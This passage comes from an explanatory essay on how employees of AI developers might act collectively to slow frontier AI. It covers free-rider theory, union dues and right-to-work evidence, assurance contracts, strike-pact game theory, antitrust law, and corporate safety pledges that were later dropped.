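Real people are less predictable than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members sometimes acted a little before they reached their thresholds or held back a little after. They drew thresholds at random around an average of 25 in groups of 100. When everyone followed Granovetter's rule exactly, only a quarter of the movements spread to nearly everyone, and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them reached full participation within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took only about ten rounds, while the results in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

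This is encouraging for organisers at large companies, because somebody may eventually fill the gap by acting on impulse. But the simulated people faced no penalty for acting too early and could drop out in the next round, whereas an employee who signs too early may lose her job before the next person joins.

### Was Olson too pessimistic?

Some of Olson's critics think he gave too little attention to the unusual people in a group. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira argue in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* that collective action usually depends on a "critical mass" of members who behave differently from the rest. Sometimes these people provide the good for everyone else. At other times they take on the burden of starting, and many others then join them.

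The outcome depends on how much each further contribution achieves. A letter probably has diminishing returns, since the first hundred names make the news and the next hundred add less. A few committed people can therefore achieve most of the effect while their colleagues free-ride. A threat to resign together may have increasing returns. A company can survive losing a few dozen people, but each further loss makes it harder to carry on, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Such a threat is hard to start because the first people to make it take a large risk and achieve little. Oliver's page of abstracts, *Research*, describes this difficulty in starting as a severe problem and recommends contracts or conventions as the most suitable solution.

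In the worked example, every member added the same 0.1 points. Suppose instead that the company will give in only if 600 people join. An employee then makes a difference only if exactly 599 others join. When only ten have joined, even someone who cares deeply about outsiders may reasonably think that joining would achieve nothing, unless she expects it to bring in others.

Marwell and Oliver also questioned Olson's view that larger groups are worse at serving their common interests. Macy and Evtushenko explain that a large group is more likely to contain a critical mass. If one employee in 500 is willing to go first, a team of ten will probably have nobody, but a company of 5,000 will have about ten. Those ten still have to find each other, which is difficult where staff hide their views. The objection to Olson is strongest for goods that cost no more to provide to many people than to a few.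 A promise to delay a dangerous model is one such good, whereas a pay rise costs the employer more for each person who receives it.

The critical mass papers rest largely on formal models and simulations, and their fame is not much evidence that the theory is right. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell found that most journal articles citing their work used a single point from it or mentioned it only in passing.

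The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", because he expected self-interested members of a large group to give nothing unless someone made them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described real communities that had managed shared resources for generations without handing them to the state or to private owners. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, had a rule dating from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the common summer pasture than he could feed through the winter.

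Ostrom found that groups succeed when their members have reliable information about costs and benefits, can talk to each other, and regard the resource as important to their own goals. Members also need to care about their reputation for keeping agreements, have informal ways to monitor and punish one another, and have leaders and trust from earlier successes. A safety team at a developer may meet most of these conditions, since its members know each other, talk daily and value their peers' good opinion. Alphabet's workforce as a whole does not. But unlike Törbel's villagers, even the safety team faces an employer that can restrict what its members know and dismiss their leaders.

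Laboratory experiments test free-riding most directly. In a typical experiment, each of four players receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one earns the group 1.6 tokens but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone keeps everything, and 32 if everyone gives everything. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 44.

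The players usually give 40–60% of their tokens when they play once, or in the first of several rounds, according to John Ledyard's 1995 survey of such experiments. If they cared only about money and understood the game, they would give nothing. Their contributions fall in later rounds. Across the final rounds of 12 experiments in which players could not punish each other, 73% of 1,042 people gave nothing (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999).

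Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) help explain the decline. They asked 44 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Half would give more as the others gave more, and about 30% would give nothing whatever the others did. When these types play together, the willing players see that others are taking advantage of them and cut their contributions. These willing players resemble Granovetter's waiting crowd more than Olson's free riders, and a campaign can keep them as long as they believe enough others are doing their part.

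In laboratory experiments, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) found that groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as large a share of their tokens as groups of four and ten when each contributed token paid every member the same amount regardless of group size. Participants in all these experiments risked only small sums, and none could lose a job for contributing.

Olson was therefore wrong if he meant that people in large groups will give nothing without compulsion or a private reward. But he was right that self-interest gives most of them very little reason to contribute, and the experiments suggest that goodwill weakens when others do not return it. This is less of a problem for letters than for unions, because each person signs a letter only once. A union at a developer would have to collect dues for years, including from people who could see colleagues getting the same protection without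 paying.

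## How do unions and campaigns keep their members?

When an employer recognises a union, the union bargains for everyone in the bargaining unit, so employees who have never paid dues get the same pay rise as those who have. American unions must represent non-payers even in states where staff can refuse to pay anything, according to *Union dues*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). Campaigns without dues have a similar difficulty, because they need people to keep taking part after the first letter.

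### Making everyone pay

The oldest way to keep members is to make membership compulsory. In a closed shop, the employer hired only union members, so no worker could free-ride. The US Congress banned closed shops in 1947. In Britain, they covered about five million workers in the late 1970s, but Conservative governments restricted them in stages. The *Employment Act 1990* made it unlawful to refuse people a job because they did or did not belong to a union.

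An agency fee is a milder arrangement that charges non-members for the cost of bargaining on their behalf but does not make them join. A recognised union at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco could negotiate one. CalChamber's *Union security agreement overview*, a guide for Californian employers, says that a contract cannot force anyone to join a union but can require non-members to pay. The National Right to Work Foundation (2026), which campaigns against such fees, agrees that California has no law to stop them. The company would have to negotiate over the fee but could refuse it.

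A union in London could not charge non-members a compulsory fee in place of dues. Section 146 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* bars employers from penalising staff for staying out of a union, and the act treats such a fee as a penalty. If the CWU and Unite win their ballot at Google DeepMind, they will bargain for the whole unit but collect money only from those who choose to join.

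Even in California, a fee would pay for only part of what a union concerned with safety might want to do. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, employees who object can limit their payments to the cost of representation, such as bargaining and enforcing the contract. A union could charge an objector for negotiating the size of a testing team, but probably not for lobbying Congress to slow AI development. The union would also need recognition before it could negotiate a contract that includes a fee, and Astral Codex Ten expects that unions at AI companies will not seek recognition.

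### What happens when the fees stop

Many American states have "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that require non-members to pay the union. The labour board's guide lists 27 such states, apparently including Michigan, which has since repealed its law.

Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, compared workers in five states that introduced right-to-work laws between 2011 and 2017 with workers in states that never had such a law. They used a large government survey and adjusted for industry, education and experience. Relative to the other states, the share of workers with a union contract fell by 1.7 percentage points in the first year and by 4 points after five years. The two groups of states had followed similar trends before the laws took effect.

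The average fall was 6.2 points among government employees but only 0.8 points in the private sector. Wisconsin accounted for much of the public-sector fall, but the state had also limited what public unions could bargain over and required them to win a vote every year to keep their status. Fortin and colleagues therefore think their main results probably overstate the effect of ending the fees. AI developers are private companies, so the private-sector figure is more relevant to them, but that figure is small partly because most private workplaces had no union to weaken.

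In June 2018 the Supreme Court ended agency fees for government employees across the country in *Janus v. AFSCME*. Bagchi (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court’s Ruling in Janus*, obtained membership records from 17 state and 376 local governments that the ruling affected. Dues-paying membership fell by about 9% in the first year and 15% within three years, or 13.5% after adjusting for changes in staff numbers. Unions lost about 22% of their members in state governments and 10% in local governments. Losses were smaller among teachers, police officers and firefighters, who have stronger traditions of union membership. Bagchi compares each government only with its own past, so the pandemic may explain some of the later losses.

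*Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (Lizzeri, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, uses states that had banned the fees before 2002 as a comparison group. Relative to those states, free-riding hardly changed for five years and then rose by about 3 percentage points. Both findings could be right if membership was also falling in the comparison states.

People with a stake disagree more sharply. The Mackinac Center, a conservative think tank that set up a hotline for people who wanted to stop paying dues, says just over one in five government workers have left their unions since the ruling. The American Bar Association's *Impact of Janus on the labor movement*, by a lawyer for the union that lost the case, says such efforts "failed to make a significant dent". Unions also recruited hard to replace the lost income. The American Federation of Teachers lost 84,600 fee payers and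 claimed 88,500 new members in 2018, according to the Mackinac Center.

By Bagchi's count, about 85% of members were still paying three years later for representation they could have had for free. That is far more than Olson's theory predicts, but most of them belonged to well-established unions. A new union at an AI developer would have to build that loyalty from scratch.

### Something extra for members

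Unions can also use selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who join or penalties only for those who do not. Legal help and strike pay are common examples. The most effective may be unemployment insurance, which unions run with state subsidies in Sweden, Denmark and Finland. This is called the Ghent system, after the Belgian city that began to subsidise union unemployment funds in 1901. Swedes can join most funds without joining the union, but many join both. Kjellberg's *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* puts union membership at about 70% of employees in these three countries. It is 50–55% in Norway, which is otherwise similar but has no such funds.

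In Sweden, unions lost members when unemployment insurance became more expensive. In January 2007 a new government raised the monthly fee for most funds from roughly 90–105 kronor to 330–365 and abolished the tax relief on it, so some workers paid six times as much. Within two years, union membership fell from 77% of employees to 71%, a loss of 245,000 people. Before that, the share had been falling by about one percentage point a year or less, and Kjellberg argues that neither the workforce nor people's attitudes could have changed enough in two years to explain the difference.

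The government later tied each fund's fee more closely to unemployment among its members, which made insurance more expensive for many blue-collar workers. By 2010, membership had fallen by 8 percentage points among blue-collar workers and 4 among white-collar workers. Kjellberg and Nergaard (2022), in *Union Density in Norway and Sweden*, add that white-collar unions limited their losses by offering supplementary income insurance.

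This supplementary insurance is the part of the Swedish system that would suit AI researchers best, because state unemployment benefit replaces little of a high salary. A union at a developer could pay members' living costs and legal bills if the company dismissed them for organising. Legal advice alone would not be enough, since a nonprofit called Psst already gives it to concerned technology workers. A British union can also offer its members a vote in its strike ballots, which are closed to non-members. Someone who joined out of concern about military contracts may value that vote more than insurance.

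The company can make offers too, and it has more money. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. They stayed after Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, as Lovely recounts.

### Pledges that depend on other people

Most safety campaigns at AI companies have no contract and collect no dues. Some supporters hold back because they are afraid to act alone, and a conditional pledge can help them. Marginal Revolution's *Assurance Contracts* (2005) gives the example of a person who agrees to help pay for a lighthouse only if enough others agree too. The organiser of an employee letter can similarly collect names in private and publish them only once a stated number of people have signed.

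Conditional pledges reassure people who fear that too few others will join, but they don't give free riders a reason to take part. The economist Alexander Tabarrok illustrates this in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) with a town that must build a dike to stop a flood. A resident who works on it alone wastes effort worth 100. If the others build it, she gains 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. The mayor can remove the risk of wasted effort by promising that work will start only if enough people come, but the resident would still gain 50 more by leaving the work to her neighbours.

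Reassurance that others will sign may be enough for a letter. In the earlier example of 100 employees, the letter stopped at one name because nobody was willing to be second. If the organiser had kept the names secret until there were 50, the 50 employees willing to sign alongside 49 others could all have signed at once. After their names appeared, the other 50 would have followed one at a time.

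Organisers have to choose carefully how many signatures a letter needs before it is published. Ten names give the signers little protection, but a letter that needs 5,000 may never appear. A leak before publication would expose the people who had signed without the protection of numbers, so staff have to trust whoever holds the list, as with "We Will Not Be Divided". A joint promise to resign has a further weakness, because anyone can back out after the first colleagues have left.

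### Paying people to pledge

Tabarrok's solution to free-riding was to reward people who pledge if the effort fails, an arrangement he called a dominant assurance contract. Suppose that something is worth $100 to each of ten people and costs $600, so all ten must contribute $60. If the total falls short, nobody pays, and the organiser gives $5 to everyone who pledged. One of the ten, deciding what to do, faces these results:

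| How many of the other nine pledge | She pledges | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | Gains $40 ($100 − $60) | Gains nothing, because the plan fails |
| Eight or fewer | Gains $5 | Gains nothing |

Pledging is better for her whatever the others do, so she does not have to guess what they will choose. If everyone reasons the same way, all ten pledge and the organiser pays no bonus.

The result changes if the plan costs $480 and needs only eight of the ten:

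| How many of the other nine pledge | She pledges | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or nine | Gains $40 | Gains $100 |
| Exactly seven | Gains $40 | Gains nothing |
| Six or fewer | Gains $5 | Gains nothing |

In the first row, she can free-ride again, because the plan succeeds without her and she keeps her $60. Tabarrok shows that the plan can still succeed, because once exactly eight people have pledged, nobody gains by switching. But the contract does not determine which two of the ten people will free-ride, and there are 45 possible pairs. He also considers a large group in which each person knows only their own value for the good. In one example, the contract that earned its organiser the most money succeeded only about half the time.

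Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas report that, in laboratory experiments, refund bonuses designed to encourage early contributions nearly doubled campaigns' success rate at very low cost. Tabarrok's summary, *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), presents the mechanism as a challenge to the view that only governments can provide public goods. He invented the mechanism and co-wrote the research, so independent tests would be more convincing.

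A campaign inside an AI developer could rarely use the stronger version. A plan that needs every employee to take part fails if even one dislikes the demand, and many employees at DeepMind accept military work. Five dollars also does not offset the risk of dismissal, and a company could claim that its staff had signed for the money. The method would be more useful for raising a legal or strike fund, because people contribute money that the organiser can return.

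### Donors instead of dues

Campaign groups outside the companies mostly rely on donors. A rich donor who cares enough about a public good can pay for it alone, so a group with such a donor does not have to persuade thousands of people to contribute. The Future of Life Institute received a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 that press reports valued at about $665 million. In early 2026 it launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Dawn. PauseAI also takes donations, but it is much smaller and volunteers do much of its work.

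Supporters have little control over a group that does not need their money. Union members have more control, since American law requires local unions to elect their officers at least every three years, and British unions must elect their leaders at least every five. Members who are still unhappy can stop paying dues. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but signing gave them no vote on how the institute spends its money. A donor who loses interest can also end a campaign that its supporters want to continue.

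Donor funding lets a group make demands that employees might reject. A union leader who called for a halt to training new models would be asking members to risk their salaries, and might lose the next election. PauseAI relies on donors, so it can make the same demand without consulting Google's employees.

### How AI staff groups lose people and leverage

Any workplace group loses members when they change jobs, but a safety campaign is likely to lose its most committed people first. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave an organisation that gets worse, though they would have complained the loudest if they had stayed. In the example of 100 employees, if the one person willing to sign first resigned, nobody would sign the letter.

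DeepMind's organisers lost one such person, Sofia Liguori, weeks before the application for recognition. She can no longer vote in the ballot or recruit colleagues at work. But former employees can help from outside, where the company cannot dismiss them, as Pamela Mishkin does with the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. A resignation therefore harms a group less if the person who leaves keeps working with it.

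Open letters can be a misleading measure of a group's strength. By September 2026, according to The Irish Times, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Each signature had required little of them. A union organiser can use a petition to learn which teams have supporters and which colleagues can persuade others, then go back to those people with a bigger request. If an open letter's organisers never contact the signers again, the letter does little to prepare them for anything harder. Even the failed April 2026 letter at Google left a list of names that would be useful to anyone trying to build a union there.

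Staff may also stay in a group but lose the leverage that made it worth joining. Lovely and Astral Codex Ten both warn that researchers are automating their own jobs, and people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" evidently take the possibility of automated research seriously. The British print unions are a discouraging precedent. In January 1986 they went on strike against Rupert Murdoch's newspapers, which had secretly equipped a plant in Wapping, east London, with computerised typesetting that needed far fewer printers. The company dismissed about 5,500 strikers and kept publishing.

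Astral Codex Ten describes good AI researchers as worth tens of millions of dollars each, which suggests they still have plenty of leverage. But high pay doesn't prove that their leverage will last, because a company racing to automate research might pay almost anything for the people who can complete the automation.

American dockworkers on the Pacific coast did better than the printers. In 1960, before containers had replaced most of their work, their union accepted new machinery in return for job guarantees and better pensions. The workforce later shrank, but each remaining dockworker handled much more cargo, so a small number of workers could still close the ports.

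AI researchers could end up like the dockworkers or the printers. If a company still needs people to check what its models produce, a few of those people could hold up the whole process by refusing. If the models can do the checking, the researchers would be in the printers' position. The dockworkers also had a recognised union when they made their bargain, but DeepMind's staff may not have one before their leverage starts to decline.

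## Can employees of rival developers act together?

Employees who win a slowdown at one developer may mostly help its competitors. Only the company that slows loses customers and prestige, while everyone, including its rivals, shares any gain in safety. Developers therefore have a free-rider problem of their own. Even a short delay matters to them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

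### Two companies and a promise to strike

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each pair of numbers below gives the value of an outcome to A and then to B, including the company's business results and its share of the benefit from a safer world.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

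Now suppose that each company's staff promise to strike if their employer races while the other slows, and that a strike would reduce the employer's payoff by 2.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the promise, a company whose rival slows gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing, so neither company has a reason to break a mutual slowdown. But the promise may not start a slowdown, because when both companies are racing, one that slows alone still drops from 1 to 0.

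Each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If A thinks B will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 3q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Slowing is better only if q is more than a half. For a strike that costs s, the condition is

q > 1/s

so a strike that cost 4 would persuade A to slow even if it gave B only a 30% chance of doing the same. A strike that cost 1 or less would change nothing.

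Companies will also discount a promise they doubt. If A sees a 60% chance that its staff would walk out, the expected cost falls to 1.2, and A would have to be more than 83% sure of B. Executives have reason to doubt, since strikers lose wages and may lower the value of their own shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

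If only A's staff make the promise, B still races, A races too, and nobody strikes. The first group to promise gives the rival no advantage, but achieves nothing until the second group joins.

Employees of rival developers might act together in a case like Astral Codex Ten's example, in which staff refuse to build a hard-to-monitor model. If OpenAI's managers argue that Anthropic will otherwise build one first, organisers at OpenAI can ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike over such a model. If they would, OpenAI's managers can no longer use that excuse.

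### What both staffs would need to see

Employees of the two companies would first have to agree on what counts as racing. "Slowing down" is harder to define than a ban on one type of model. UA.News notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it postponed its main training run, and a suspicious OpenAI employee might consider that research racing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

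Employees at each company would then need to know what both companies were doing. They cannot see a rival's training runs, and many cannot see all of their own employer's. If they shared this information directly, they might reveal trade secrets, and OpenAI's dismissals in October showed that a company may fire employees it suspects of doing so.

An outside auditor could check whether either company had crossed the agreed line. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. That auditor could also report to employees at both companies without revealing how the models work.

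*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. But Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, an evaluator might miss a project that should trigger a strike.

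The promise also can't deter executives unless they know about it. They would want to know how many people had made it and whether the company could train a model without them.

### How car workers took wages out of competition

The American car industry shows how a union can stop companies from gaining an advantage by refusing its terms. After the Second World War, the United Auto Workers usually picked one of Detroit's three big manufacturers when their contracts ran out and threatened to strike there first. The chosen company knew that the other two would take its customers while its factories stood idle, so it had reason to settle. The union then demanded much the same terms from the others. This practice, called pattern bargaining, made a pay rise easier for the first company to accept because its competitors would soon have to pay it too.

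AI employees would find it hard to copy what the car workers did. One union represented workers at all three car companies, and their contracts expired at the same time. Wages are also easier to compare across companies than training plans, which AI developers keep secret.

The pattern weakened when the UAW made concessions to keep Chrysler out of bankruptcy in 1979, and again when Japanese manufacturers opened non-union plants in the United States in the 1980s. By 2008 the Detroit companies had less than half of the American market. Non-union companies still sometimes follow the pattern. Toyota and Honda raised pay at their American plants within weeks of the UAW's 2023 settlements, probably in part to keep the union out.

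A developer might adopt a rival's safety commitment to keep its researchers from leaving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He claims that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Nobody outside Anthropic has tested this claim. A practice that helps recruitment also probably spreads more easily than one that delays a company by months.

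### Why executives fear antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, because rivals would be promising not to develop or sell products. The terms that make a pause work, such as notification, checks and penalties, would also help prove that an agreement existed.

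An agreement between rival developers to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that a court would look more favorably on companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Such a deal would carry less legal risk, but each company could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

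Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI six days after the companies' leaders publicly agreed in September that a slowdown was needed. The subscribers cite the July employee petition as evidence that coordination began earlier, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. No ruling on whether the companies broke the law was public by early December.

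### Would a deal between unions be safer?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that unions could negotiate a slowdown when executives cannot, because agreements between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. American law now partly supports this argument, but in 1908 the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott, and individual members became liable for damages.

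Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914, which declared that human labour is not a commodity, but judges read it narrowly. The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 then stopped federal courts from banning most peaceful strikes. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read these laws together and held that a union is exempt from antitrust law as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. According to Roberts, Raut and Buckman (2025), there were few antitrust cases against organised labour in the following decades.

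Two groups of employees would meet the second condition if each promised to strike against its own employer, without help from managers. The first condition is harder to meet because, while protecting researchers' jobs from automation is plainly in their own interest, preventing human extinction is an interest they share with everyone. A strike with a political motive can still be protected. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Norris–LaGuardia Act applied to Florida dockworkers who refused to load goods for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. That ruling limited court orders to end a strike but did not settle whether customers could claim damages.

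Unions' antitrust exemption is narrower when employers take part. In *Allen Bradley* (1945), a New York electricians' union had arranged for local contractors to buy only from local manufacturers that employed its members. This shut out other manufacturers and raised prices. The Supreme Court ruled that the union had lost its exemption by helping businesses control the market.

*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) comes closest to Alexander's proposal. The Court said that a union may decide on its own to demand the same wages from every employer, as the UAW did, but may not agree with one group of employers to impose those wages on others. By the same logic, OpenAI's staff could demand a slowdown and hope that Anthropic's staff did too. OpenAI's managers would most want a promise that Anthropic would face the same terms, but the staff would be in legal trouble if they made one.

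On the day it decided *Pennington*, the Court also let stand a Chicago butchers' contract that stopped shops from selling fresh meat in the evening. The rule limited what customers could buy, but it also set butchers' working hours. A contract that gave testers a minimum number of weeks before each release might survive on similar grounds. A ban on training a model would be harder to defend because it is less closely tied to anyone's working hours.

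An informal safety group that signed a deal with a developer outside collective bargaining could also be denied the antitrust exemption. In *Connell* (1975), a plumbers' union pressed a Texas building company to hire only unionised subcontractors. The union did not represent the company's own employees or want to, and the Court refused to exempt the agreement. *Key Development in the Nonstatutory Labor Exemption to the Antitrust Law* (Cernak, 2026) says a recent decision may broaden the exemption for such agreements.

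Alexander is therefore right about promises that employees make to one another, but wrong if he means that companies can safely use those promises to make a deal. He concedes in his notes that his example may be on the border of legality, especially if it looks like a "nod-and-wink deal" between Altman and Amodei. Altman's offer to slow down alongside rivals would help a plaintiff who claimed that the unions were acting for management. Alexander expects any penalties to be weak and come too late to matter, but Felstead points out that a successful antitrust plaintiff can collect three times its losses, which a company's lawyers would take seriously.

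### Strikes aimed at another company

Both countries also restrict secondary action, in which workers pressure a company other than the one they have a dispute with. A promise by Anthropic's staff to strike if Anthropic races is not secondary action, because it targets their own employer's conduct.

Since 1947, American law has banned most secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company to stop doing business with another. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, so a strike by Google's engineers to make Google cut Anthropic off could be a powerful way to slow Anthropic if its own staff would not act. But the strike would almost certainly be illegal, even if its motive were political. In 1982, the Supreme Court let an importer of Russian wood sue the dockworkers' union for damages after dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan.

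British law protects strikers only in a dispute with their own employer. Staff at Google DeepMind could not lawfully strike just to support Anthropic's staff. A strike against Google over its training plans might not count as a dispute about employment either, if the strike depended on what Anthropic did. Staff would also have to hold a ballot and give notice before striking, which would slow their response.

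### Developers that stay outside

Alexander accepts that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build a model that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had refused to build. In the two-company example, suppose that a third developer always races, which reduces the payoff of each company that slows by 1.5 but doesn't affect a company that races. Each company then gets 1.5 if both slow, while a company that breaks away gets 2 even after a strike. The slowdown fails unless a strike reduces the payoff from breaking away by more than 2.5.

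How much an outsider gains from a slowdown depends on how far behind it is and how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up a small part of that lead, but a year's delay could use up all of it.

Chinese employees would find it hard to join a strike pact. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982 and allows only one union federation, which the Communist Party controls. Employees have supported each other across borders before. In 2019 Chinese programmers protested on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, against working twelve hours a day, six days a week. Microsoft employees then signed a letter asking the company to keep the protest page online. Stopping work that the Chinese government considers strategic would be much more dangerous for Chinese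 researchers than either of those actions was for the people involved.

### Why employees turned to governments

A law could apply to every developer in a country, including those whose staff are content. It could also punish a company for racing even when its rivals race. In the original example, with a fine of 2 for racing, a company would get 2 by racing and 3 by slowing if its rival slowed, and −1 by racing and 0 by slowing if its rival raced. Slowing would be better either way, so mutual racing would no longer be stable. Staff could threaten to strike on the same terms, but to carry out the threat they would have to damage their own employer while a rival pulled ahead.

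This helps explain why "Pacing the Frontier" addressed Washington. Experts told Nolan that the developers wanted government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. A law that did this would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Asking for such a law is also fairly safe, because *Pennington* allows competitors to lobby officials together. Even the subscribers suing over the slowdown say they do not object to joint lobbying.

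According to The AI Daily Brief, the most common criticism of the petition was that the signers wanted the government to stop work they could simply stop doing themselves. This is unfair to individual employees, because one person stopping work will not change what rivals do. The criticism is stronger when applied to 1,200 people at competing companies. They had the beginnings of a network they could have used to promise to stop if others did too, but they chose to write to the government instead.

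The federal government may not help the companies soon. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, and Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the companies from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei now wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors.

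An American law would not bind developers in China, and Chinese state media are suspicious of American plans for a slowdown. China Daily compared the September proposal to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what its developers train.

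## Do the commitments last once the campaign ends?

Campaigners who cannot get a law have to rely on a company's promise, which the company can later withdraw. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2023, OpenAI offered a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. No public campaign had demanded either commitment. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators, and staff pressure probably sped this up.

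### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's 2018 principles included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list covered weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles still allowed Google to sell many other kinds of software to militaries.

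The pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security approvals. But Project Maven continued without Google and, according to Computer Weekly, has helped with targeting in the Iran war.

Google's pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance was still online on 30 January 2025 (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). Google removed it on 4 February. The new text promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google did not highlight the removal in its blog post. It wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*) and argued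 that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Love, Solon and Alba confirmed the old wording from screenshots.

Anyone could read Google's list, but only insiders could tell whether a contract broke it, and nobody could fine the company for deleting it. The deletion brought Google bad press and a union drive at DeepMind, which began that month. A little over a year later, Google agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon.

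### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

By May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source quoted by Quartz said OpenAI had never settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

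OpenAI later told US senators that it was keeping the promise and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, but the original announcement had named one team. Without figures on how OpenAI divided its computing power, nobody outside the company could check whether it was keeping this broader version either.

The main consequence of this for the company was losing staff. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). By August at least eight more researchers had left, including John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). They did not necessarily all leave over computing power, but many of the people best placed to complain about it had gone.

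### Anthropic's promise to pause

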